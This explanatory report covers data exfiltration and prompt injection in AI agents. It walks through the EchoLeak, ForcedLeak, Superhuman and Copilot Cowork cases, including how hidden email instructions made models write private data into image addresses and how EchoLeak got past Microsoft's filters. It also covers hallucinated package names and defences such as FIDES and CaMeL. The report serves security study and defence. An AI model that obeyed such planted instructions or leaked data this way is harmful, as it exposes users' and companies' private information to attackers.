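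The newer guide adds that the tool refuses an address that appears to contain a password or access key, unless the user or the developer's instructions supplied that password or key. There is no such check for names or diagnoses. Anthropic acknowledges a remaining risk, and the English guide advises developers to use the tool only in trusted settings or with data that isn't sensitive. It also warns that websites may keep whatever an address contains, even when the customer has arranged for Anthropic to retain nothing.

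The two rules can give different results. If Claude or ChatGPT remembers the address of a well-known article from its training, ChatGPT can probably open it at once because the address is likely to be in OpenAI's index, while Claude has to find it through a search first. The results differ again when an email contains a link, unique to one customer, that confirms an order when opened. That link should not be in a public index, so under OpenAI's rule ChatGPT could not open it at once. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude could fetch it if a developer's tool had retrieved the email, because Claude did not write the address. The fetch would place the order, though it would leak nothing to an attacker.

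### Lists of trusted sites

A simpler rule would let agents open only well-known sites. OpenAI thinks this helps but isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link to a trusted site can lead to an attacker's. People also visit far more sites than any list can include, so a strict list produces frequent false alarms.

A trusted site may also pass data to strangers, as in several of the cases Willison collected. Superhuman, an email assistant, allowed content from Google's document service, which also hosts forms that anyone can create. A form there stored data that arrived in a GET request, so an attacker could use one to collect the contents of a user's emails. The company treated this as urgent and fixed it. Antigravity's default list of allowed sites included one built to record incoming requests and show them to whoever set up the page. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent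 that works with a user's files, could reach Anthropic's servers, where an attacker with an account could receive uploaded files.

Lists of trusted web domains also go out of date. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, kept a domain on its list after the domain's registration had expired. Researchers bought the domain and showed that Salesforce's agent would send customer data to it. Salesforce corrected the list and then restricted the links its agent could generate.

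In each of these cases, somebody approved a site based on who ran it, when the important question was who could read what was sent there. Only the site's operator can answer that reliably, and the answer may change when the site adds a feature.

Still, lists are worth having where an agent's task is narrow. Anthropic offers them to developers alongside its own rule. Willison considered them stronger protection than the rule, provided that no site on the list could pass data to an attacker, which he called tricky to ensure. A company can probably ensure this for an agent that reads only the company's own manuals, but it can't for an assistant that has to browse the whole web.

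### Whether to ask the user

Even if any read can leak data, the usual objection to having an agent ask before each one is that people who see too many requests stop reading them. OpenAI argues against strict lists on this basis, saying that frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking. It gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible, and Kaptein and colleagues have a similar worry about reviewers under time pressure. An agent may open dozens of pages to answer one question, nearly all of them harmless, so a user asked about each page would quickly learn to approve without checking.

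Asking for approval only once is no better. As *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out, a user who approves a web search tool approves every request it will make, without seeing the individual addresses. Even a user who checked each request could miss a leak, because interfaces often shorten the addresses they display and most people couldn't read encoded data.

Software can do most of the checking. Looking up an address in an index or in the record of the conversation takes no human attention and works as well on the hundredth request as on the first. Users then see only the requests that the check could not clear. OpenAI says that ChatGPT rarely has to block a transmission or ask about one. Most people are much better able to decide whether to send a particular sentence to a particular site than whether an agent should have permission to browse.

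This reply is convincing for data in addresses, where the software has something definite to compare. It works less well for the other effects. An index cannot show what a server will do when it receives a request, so website owners have to keep deletions and orders off ordinary links, as the HTTP standard has long recommended. An agent can reduce the risk by browsing without the user's logins unless the task needs them, though a personal link that confirms an order would still work. Checking the address also does not show whether the page contains hostile instructions.

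Automatic checks are more promising for unauthorised and unlogged reads, as long as they run where the data is stored. If the operating system protects a password file, the restriction applies to the command shell as well as to the file viewer. The hospital could likewise have its records system enforce access rights and log every retrieval of a patient's details by any program, including from the overnight copy. The system would then either log the retrieval prompted by the nurse's question or refuse it, without anyone having to approve it.

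## Text that software acts on

Anthropic's rule about web addresses applies when Claude uses its fetch tool. If Claude instead writes an address in an ordinary reply, the program that displays the reply may open the address automatically, and the rule will not prevent that. Similarly, a developer may run code from a reply, or an application may pass a model's query straight to a database. In each case the model has only generated text, so a permission check on tool calls is not triggered.

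The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a community that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines this weakness as failing to check and clean a model's output sufficiently before other software receives it. Anyone who can influence the model's prompt can influence its output, and so gains indirect access to whatever software the output reaches. OWASP treats people believing a wrong answer as a separate problem, called overreliance.

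Improper output handling ranked fifth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it ranks tenth in the 2026 list. The drop is weak evidence that the danger has shrunk, because most of the cases below also involve prompt injection, which ranks first.

### Who decides that text should do something

Chat products often display replies written in Markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark headings, links and images. To show an image, the user's browser or app requests it from the address in the reply, and that address can contain private data, which the request then sends to the server. The product's developers made this possible by choosing to load images automatically. If they also let replies include working web code, the browser may run that code while the user is logged in. OWASP recommends encoding the output so that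 the browser shows the code as text.

A link preview can have the same effect without any image in the reply. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, points out that chat services such as Slack and Discord create previews automatically, so an agent could leak data just by posting a link there. The chat service's designers decided that it should interpret the text this way, but the agent's developer also has some control, because an app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages.

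With generated code, the interpreter is the developer's computer. The developer decides to run the code, or has already allowed an agent to run code without asking. Code often begins with a command to install a package, which is ready-made software from a public registry. That command runs another interpreter, the package manager, which downloads whatever somebody has published under that name.

Some applications let a model turn a user's request in ordinary language into a query, which a database then executes. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks for a query that deletes every table, and the database runs it because nobody checked it. The usual protection against SQL injection helps when the model only fills in a value, but not when it writes the whole command. The developer could still connect the model through an account without permission to delete anything.

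Finally, another agent may read the output as an instruction. Whoever connected the two agents made that possible, perhaps unintentionally. OWASP describes a chatbot that sends its reply, unchecked, to an extension that also has administrative functions, causing the extension to shut down for maintenance.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files they can open. In January 2025, Aim Security reported to Microsoft that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak what it found. Aim published the weakness on 11 June 2025 under the name EchoLeak.

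Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, their study of the case, that Copilot could not send emails by itself. A list of its tools would therefore have shown no obvious way to send data out. It only showed an answer to the employee who had asked, which looked like mere display.

But the answer could contain an image. If the attacker's email turned up in Copilot's search along with private material, the model could follow the email's hidden instructions and write some of that material into the image's address. The employee's software would then request the image as soon as the answer appeared. The employee didn't have to click anything or even open the email, and would have seen at most a broken picture.

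Microsoft had built defences against much of this. A classifier looked for hostile instructions in incoming emails, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule allowed images only from approved domains. The researchers got past all of them. They worded the email as if it were addressed to a person, and they used a less common way of writing links and images that the filter did not catch. The approved domains included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other sites.

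According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history, the documents Copilot had retrieved, and the names of the user and the organisation. Aim thinks Copilot's default settings very likely put most organisations at risk. An organisation could have avoided the risk by configuring Copilot to ignore external emails.

Microsoft scored the weakness at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores appear in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

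The repair took about five months. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that this was very long for such a problem. He said Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further issues in May. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral describe later changes that strip some links and embedded images from outside content. They also mention reports of an option that keeps outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts but makes its answers less complete.

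Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers, and according to SC Media, the company said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited it in a real attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. The data would have passed through Microsoft's own Teams service, so the company was probably better placed than its customers to look for signs of an attack.

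### Three later cases

ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's agent for sales and customer service. Researchers bought an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted. The hostile text arrived through a web form for prospective customers and took effect when an employee asked Agentforce to process the enquiry. As with EchoLeak, the data leaked out through the address of an image. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports a severity score of 9.4.

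Salesforce received the report on 28 July and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* adds that customers were advised to search their existing enquiries for unusual submissions. That was sensible because, according to SecurityWeek, an attack had a good chance of going unnoticed.

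Superhuman's leak through a Google Form also used an image, which loaded when the assistant showed a summary of the user's recent mail. In tests described in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, one reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported the problem on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features on Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday. Further findings and patches followed until 11 January 2026, the day before publication.

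PromptArmor found a similar image flaw in the writing assistant Grammarly, which belongs to the same company. The risk was lower because the assistant appeared to process only the open document and the user's own questions. An automatically loaded image can leak only information in the model's context, so the risk from the same display setting can vary greatly between products.

Copilot Cowork, another Microsoft agent, differs from the other cases because it made a tool call. Microsoft's documentation says Cowork asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison covered in May 2026, found that Cowork sent messages to the user without asking, and that no setting could change this.

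The exception allowed data to leak even though the messages went only to the user, because they could contain images from outside sites, which loaded when the user opened the message. In PromptArmor's test, the image addresses contained download links that worked for anyone who had them, so an attacker could fetch whole files. The attack succeeded in all five trials. An approval prompt before sending might not have helped, because Cowork's record of its activity did not show the contents of the hostile message.

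PromptArmor described this as a design risk, not a specific bug, and published it to warn users. Administrators can block file downloads, but then people cannot print those files or open them in Microsoft's desktop programs.

| Case | What counted as harmless | Why that was wrong | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Showing an answer to the employee who asked | Displaying the answer requested an image, and the address could carry private data | Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers |
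| ForcedLeak | Images from a domain on Salesforce's approved list | The domain had expired, so anyone could buy it | Salesforce recovered the domain and blocked output to untrusted addresses |
| Superhuman | Images from Google's document service | The same service accepts form entries through a web address | Superhuman disabled the affected features, then patched them |
| Copilot Cowork | Messages to the user's own inbox or Teams account | Opening the message loaded images from outside sites | PromptArmor reported no fix and advised restricting access and downloads |

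Researchers demonstrated all four weaknesses, and none has a publicly known victim. The same is true of a similar image leak in OpenAI's Codex, which PromptArmor reported in April 2026 and OpenAI has since fixed. These cases show that the attacks work on products in ordinary use, but not how often criminals try them. A successful attack might also go unnoticed, since office software loads images all day.

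### Packages that do not exist

Generated code can do harm even if no attacker has influenced the prompt. Models sometimes name packages that nobody has published. The install command then usually fails, but anyone can register the unused name, and after that the same command installs whatever the new owner has put there. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, measured how often models name software packages that don't exist. He gave about 40,000 programming requests to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and checked the packages they named against the live registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. An earlier study with the same requests found averages of 5.2% for commercial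 models and 21.7% for open ones in 2024. The open model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones.

This is hard to measure. Churilov's earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong, since the name a Python program uses for a package can differ from the name used to install it. He also tested models without access to a registry, and an agent that looks up each package first might do better. Companies have released stronger models since he ran the test in April 2026.

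Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that 39% of the packages named by a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters did not exist. A larger model from the same family invented 13% of its Python packages but 45% of those for Rust, a less widely used language.

The wording of the request also matters. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user with a deadline asked for help with a package that did not exist, and 16 of 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. Another model attributed an invented package to Microsoft, which gave the reader a reason not to check whether it existed.

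An attacker needs to know which names to register, and the overlap between models' errors makes those names easier to predict. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, although outsiders cannot register every one of them. He meant to keep the list private, but it was accidentally public for about six months, which let him test whether publication attracts attackers. In that time, 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones were registered, about 1% of each group. A sample this size could have revealed only a large effect.

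Most of those 25 registrations prove little, because Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the packages and researchers sometimes reserve names to protect people. One package did contain malware, and the JavaScript registry removed it. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

Download counts show that people or programs do act on package names that models invent. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas recounts a 2024 experiment in which Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, uploaded an empty package under a name that models kept suggesting. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. The Chinese technology company Alibaba had copied the install command into its documentation.

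Another invented name spread through skill files, which are sets of instructions, usually in ordinary text, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In October 2025 somebody published 47 skills that a model had written, and at least two included an instruction to run a tool called react-codeshift. The tool did not exist, though its name combined those of two real ones. By January 2026, the instruction was in 237 code repositories, including one where it had been translated into Japanese. Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that he registered the name and, after a first-day burst of downloads from automated scanners, recorded one to four a day.

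Eriksen attributes the steady downloads to agents following the skills. This is plausible, though download counts alone can't show who made the requests. His package was harmless. He recommends that people review skills as carefully as code, because the files look like documentation but agents carry out the instructions in them.

Models also get the names of repositories and skills wrong. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes controlled tests in which several popular agents fetched material that the researchers had registered under invented names, then followed the instructions in it.

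The closest thing to a case with victims is a malicious JavaScript package whose name is a shortened version of a real tool's name. Durnas reports that it still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Some of the computers that downloaded it may well have run the malware. But she concedes that nobody can prove the attacker chose the name because models generate it, and some downloads may come from old documentation or from other packages that depend on it.

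Checking that a package exists before installing it doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names their detector flagged already belonged to real packages, mostly poor imitations of well-known projects. Durnas recommends checking who published a package and when, and treating installation by an agent as a privileged operation. In this report's terms, she wants the install command to count as an action even when it first appears as a line in a reply.

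### Whether the display or the model is at fault

A model developer could argue that in EchoLeak its model only wrote text, and that Microsoft's display software sent the data. The repairs partly support this argument, since Microsoft, Salesforce and Superhuman fixed their products mainly by changing the software around the model. Using a better model did not prevent the attack in PromptArmor's test of Copilot Cowork. The same hostile text worked on Claude Opus 4.7, which leaked more documents than the automatic setting because it searched for them more thoroughly.

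OWASP similarly advises developers to treat the model as they would any other user, which means not trusting what it writes. Web developers have long had to sanitize strangers' comments before showing them to other visitors, and the output of a model that reads strangers' emails deserves the same caution.

However, the display software could not have leaked the data without the model. Email programs have loaded images from strangers for decades. Usually the sender learns only that somebody opened the message, because they have to write the image's address in advance, without knowing what else is in the inbox. In EchoLeak, the model read the private material and wrote a new address that contained it. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, traces the problem to the missing division between instructions and data that David C describes. Gruss gave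 Goldman a similar diagnosis, but thought the problem could be fixed either in models or in the applications around them.

The leak through the image would not have happened if the model had not followed the email's instructions, or if the software had not loaded outside images. So asking whether the model or the software caused the leak doesn't settle who was at fault.

Blocking outside images in the display is the better of the two remedies because software can refuse every one, whereas nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore every hostile instruction. But this fix covers only images. PromptArmor found that Superhuman's assistant could also leak emails without an image, by opening a web address during a search.

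The reply that the model and the display are one system is strongest when one company supplies both. Microsoft decided which emails Copilot would read, which model would process them and how the answer would appear. Customers could not buy these parts separately and had no practical way to test how they worked together. Copilot Cowork is an even clearer example, because it is harmless for an agent to send its user a note and normal for an email program to load images when each is considered alone. PromptArmor likewise describes the agent's capabilities as benign in isolation.

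Even the official descriptions of EchoLeak differ on where one component ends and another begins. A flaw's severity score depends partly on whether it affects resources beyond the authority of the component that contains it. Microsoft treated EchoLeak as having this effect and scored it 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database did not and scored it 7.5. This difference accounts for much of the gap, and the rest comes from a disagreement about whether an attacker could alter data.

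The type of flaw is uncertain too. In August 2025, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed it as command injection. Microsoft's current category is broader and concerns output that a "downstream component" uses. That component could be the browser that received Copilot's answer or the model that received the email.

Google's treatment of its programming tool Antigravity shows how a supplier can use the distinction. According to a researcher whom Willison quotes, Google marked a report about leaks through images as "intended behavior". Google may well have intended images to display automatically, but it surely didn't intend the tool to leak a customer's code to a stranger. Judging the display feature separately made it possible to dismiss the report without considering what the whole product did.

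The one-system reply is weaker when the parts belong to different companies. When an agent posts a link in Slack, the agent's developer knows that it has read private emails, but Slack knows only that an app posted a link. When a model invents a package name, the model's maker, the author of a skill file, the registry and the developer may never have dealt with one another. None of them controls the whole chain, and the registry cannot tell whether a model or a person wrote an install command.

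In these cases the best candidate for responsibility is the party that connects the model's output to the software that interprets it. Slack's designers could hardly have planned for every agent, but a developer who builds one for Slack can learn that Slack fetches links to preview them and can turn the previews off. The developer can also decide whether the agent may install packages without a person's approval. A model's maker cannot make these choices for every product that uses the model, though it can warn developers that some of the model's output will contain invented names or an attacker's instructions.

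## Following the information instead of classifying the action

A permission gate works only if someone has correctly judged which steps are dangerous. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but it ran ping, a simple network test, without asking. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, hidden instructions in a code file could use this to leak a secret key, because the address lookup that ping does first can carry data.

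Information flow control, an older approach in computer security, does not require classifying ping. It labels information and sets rules about where information with each label may go. A rule that a key may not leave the developer's computer forbids sending it by email, in an image's address or through ping. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes ordinary access control as a gate, since it determines only whether a program may reach a resource. Information flow control also covers what happens to the information afterwards.

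### Labels and lattices

In 1973 D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation published a model for keeping secrets, in which sensitive information must not flow to any destination that lacks the authority to receive it. In 1977 K. J. Biba, also at MITRE, described the counterpart for integrity, which means how far data can be trusted. In Biba's model, data of low integrity must not influence anything that requires high integrity. For example, a stranger's email shouldn't determine who receives a payment, even if the email contains no secrets.

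Dorothy Denning gave this approach its general form in 1976. Every piece of data has a label, and the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If the only labels are "public" and "secret", their join is "secret". Labels can also list permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

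Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, write the rules of Bell and LaPadula and of Biba as one condition. Data may flow from a source $s$ to a destination $d$ only if

$$C(s) \sqsubseteq C(d) \quad \text{and} \quad I(d) \sqsubseteq I(s),$$

where $C$ is the level of confidentiality, $I$ is the level of trust, and $\sqsubseteq$ means "no higher than". The destination must have clearance for data at least that secret, and it must not demand more trust than the source deserves.

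Anything a program computes from labeled data inherits the label, which security researchers call taint. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted too, however sensible it looks.

### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the tradition its strictest definition in 1982. If two runs of a system differ only in their secret inputs, an outsider must see the same thing in both. Write $d_1 =_L d_2$ when two starting states agree on everything public, and $P(d)$ for the state after program $P$ has run. The program satisfies noninterference if, for all $d_1$ and $d_2$,

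$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; P(d_1) =_L P(d_2).$$

This definition does not depend on which steps count as actions. Suppose an agent checks an employee's medical file and books a taxi to the clinic only if a treatment is due. The booking contains no medical information, but whether the taxi company receives one depends on the file, so the agent violates noninterference. This is an implicit flow, whereas copying a line from the file into the booking would be an explicit flow.

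Few useful agents could meet this standard. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, say that enforcing it would essentially mean that once an agent may have read a secret, it could no longer call any tool with publicly visible effects. They aim for a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the combined effect on stored data of the particular steps that the agent took. Explicit secrecy requires that

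$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2).$$

This condition applies the same steps to both states. It therefore rules out copying a secret to somewhere public but doesn't cover what the choice of steps reveals, so the taxi booking would pass. The model also leaves out leaks through timing.

### How FIDES handles a stranger's email

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a planner called FIDES. A planner is the part of the harness that controls what the model sees next and passes on the model's tool call requests.

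In FIDES, code around each tool first labels what the tool returns, marking it as trusted or untrusted and recording who may read it. Developers can label a whole result or separate fields, such as an email's subject and body. FIDES treats the user's request and the developer's instructions as trusted and public by default.

The model's context, meaning everything it has read so far, gets the join of all the labels in it. Since nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a model's reply, the reply gets the label of the whole context.

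Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. A consequential call may go ahead only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. Data may go out through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is allowed to read the data.

With these rules alone, a single untrusted email would block consequential tools for the rest of the task. To avoid this, when a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, the FIDES planner stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

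Sometimes the model needs to know what a variable contains. It can reveal the contents, which adds their label to the context, or it can ask a second, isolated model that has no tools. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had proposed this arrangement. FIDES can force the isolated model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes or no in the context, because one bit is too little to hold an instruction.

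Suppose Ana tells her agent to open a new email and, if the sender asks about prices, send the company's price file to her colleague Ben. The email is from a stranger and contains hidden text telling the agent to send the file to the stranger instead. The company labels emails from strangers untrusted but public, lets only Ana and Ben read the price file, and treats sending a message as a consequential action.

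| Step | Label on the new data | Context if the model reads everything | Context if FIDES hides data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The agent opens the email | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The isolated model reports whether the email asks about prices | Untrusted, public, yes or no only | (No such step) | Untrusted by one yes or no, public |
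| The agent opens the price file | Trusted, Ana and Ben only | Untrusted, Ana and Ben only | Unchanged |
| The agent tries to send the file to the stranger | | Refused under both rules | Refused because the stranger may not read the file |
| The agent tries to send the file to Ben | | Refused because the context is untrusted | Allowed |

An agent that reads everything might obey the hidden text. The policy would stop the resulting message, but it would also stop the message to Ben that Ana wanted. When FIDES hides the data, the main model never sees the hidden text, and the stranger can influence only the yes-or-no answer. At worst, a false yes would send Ben a file he is allowed to read.

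Nobody had to decide whether opening the email was an action, but the company still has to classify tool calls as consequential or not and say who can read each channel.

### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 36 attacks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner without policies. None succeeded against the same planner with policies or against FIDES.

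The advantage of FIDES was that it completed more tasks with policies in place. Averaged equally over the four settings, it completed 50% of tasks with policies, compared with 42% for the basic planner. Without policies, the basic planner completed 84%. FIDES did worse than the basic planner in the travel setting, where GPT-4o had trouble handling the variables. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES's average lead grew from 8 points to 16.

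The zero depends on two choices. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack uses it. This tests the checks cleanly but doesn't show how well a company would label its own data. They also reviewed the results by hand and set aside some cases that AgentDojo had scored as successful attacks, including ones that altered a text without changing the agent's steps.

Some of the lost tasks can't be recovered with a better model. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks these by design, because it gives the same label to an honest supplier's instruction and a thief's when both arrive in an untrusted document.

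### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. CaMeL also uses two models, but the main one writes the whole plan before any outside data arrives.

In the design described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. In one example, the program reads messages from a chat channel, uses a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message to that address.

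A hidden instruction in the chat cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the chat. But the instruction can still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy uses this record to allow or refuse each tool call. For instance, a policy could refuse to send anything to an address from an untrusted source. TechSpot reports that CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm a step.

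FIDES can choose each step based on the result of the last one, which suits a request such as completing today's items on a to-do list. CaMeL must write its plan before reading the list. But FIDES may have to reveal the list to its model, and the policy may then block the tools it needs.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed the system after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress". Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on teams of agents, using five models and tasks adapted from AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent ran it. They had configured no data policies, so the reduction came from the separation of plan and data alone. They describe the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and expect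 it to shrink as models get better at planning. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival defence, found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters because the programs it generates are longer than ordinary tool requests.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* finds that a team of agents can be vulnerable even when CaMeL protects each one. In one test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained a hidden instruction, and the coordinator passed a summary to a notification agent. The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans exactly. But the notification agent received the summary as part of its own instructions, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, any such team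 has this weakness if even one of its tools can return untrusted data.

The remedy is to send untrusted values between agents through a separate channel, so that the second agent's planner never reads them. This reduced successful attacks to 0.0%. It also reduced usefulness further, though only modestly for the strongest models.

Another benefit of a fixed plan is that software can check it before anything happens. CaMeL's own policies check one call at a time. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, a plan without that approval fails only when it reaches the disconnection, after the earlier steps have taken effect. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan first and ask the model to repair it if it fails. Their method takes into account runs that might never occur, so it rejects some safe plans.

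### Agents that keep what they have read

An agent with a memory can store an attacker's text and act on it later. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and keep its details. The invoice lists an attacker's bank account. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The false account number is enough to misdirect the payment, so the invoice need not contain any instruction to the agent.

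The SPA system stores each result with its label. The planner, which runs once per request, receives only a description of what is stored. If the plan retrieves a stored account number, the number keeps its original label. Before any tool runs, a checker follows the labels through the plan and rejects the plan if an untrusted value would reach a tool that requires a trusted one. SPA is stricter than FIDES about implicit flows. If a step runs only when a secret condition holds, SPA treats the step as equally secret.

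Girrens and Wang tested it with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on AgentDojo and on their own version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single requests | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several linked requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several linked requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

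Planning before reading had already stopped nearly every attack. Adding the label checks cut the number of completed tasks almost in half and lowered the attack success rate by a fraction of a percentage point. The remaining 0.2% includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

This doesn't show that the labels are useless. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used hardly tests delayed effects, and they leave for future work the case where a false value, like the account number, becomes dangerous in a later request. Their test clearly shows that the labels make the system less useful, but it doesn't establish whether they help.

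### Checking afterwards what influenced what

FIDES, CaMeL and SPA must decide whether to allow a call before it goes ahead. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a tool called NeuroTaint to examine the record of a finished run. NeuroTaint looks for text from an untrusted source in the inputs of a sensitive tool call, including text that the agent has reworded. If it finds none, it asks a model whether the agent would still have made the call had the source contained something neutral. It also stores its records, so it can trace information that an agent saved in one session and used in another.

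A comparison of NeuroTaint with FIDES used 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, information from an untrusted source is expected to reach or influence a sensitive tool call.

| | Flows found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 |

The false alarms reveal a weakness of conservative labels. FIDES treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of a flow, even if no information travelled along it. If an agent reads a web page and then writes a report that uses nothing from the page, FIDES still raises an alarm. Some false alarms are unavoidable in a system that has to decide before the message goes out.

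The misses are harder to interpret. On four of the 20 frameworks, the FIDES baseline raised no alarms, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Cai and colleagues also say that FIDES cannot detect when untrusted text changes which tool the agent picks. But in the original design, a call inherits the label of everything the model has read, so the policy would block a consequential call that came from an untrusted context. The result may reflect how they adapted FIDES for detection more than how well it works as a defence. On two older benchmarks, which test only whether the agent did something unsafe, the two systems scored almost the same.

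### The lethal trifecta

A cruder rule that needs no labels comes from Willison (2025), who warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. He writes elsewhere that an agent with all three has "a nasty security hole".

The rule is about the combination of private data, untrusted text and external communication. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing. An outsider has no way to instruct an agent that reads only trusted text, and an agent that can't communicate externally can't deliver what it finds. In the worked example, opening the email, opening the file and sending a message are each routine for an office assistant, so none of them would stand out as the mistake on a list of dangerous actions.

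A customer can apply the rule before the agent has done anything, such as when choosing a product or deciding which accounts to connect. The hard part is recognising the third ingredient. When Aim Security found EchoLeak, Copilot had no tool for sending emails, but information could still leave through the images in its answers.

Willison's rule is also less precise than labels. Ana's agent has all three ingredients, so the rule would require removing one, while FIDES would let her keep all three and block only particular flows. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files is dangerous even if it has no private data and no way to send data out. Biba's integrity rule covers that case because it bars untrusted text from influencing the deletion.

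Willison's rule trades usefulness for security, and others accept the same trade. In June 2025 he recommended *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. Its patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Labels that spread

Since a model's reply inherits the labels of everything it read, a long task tends to end with all the data marked secret and untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion" and says it defeats the purpose of tracking labels. It can happen quickly. In SPA, with label checks on, about 53% of single-request runs ended because the checker rejected the plan.

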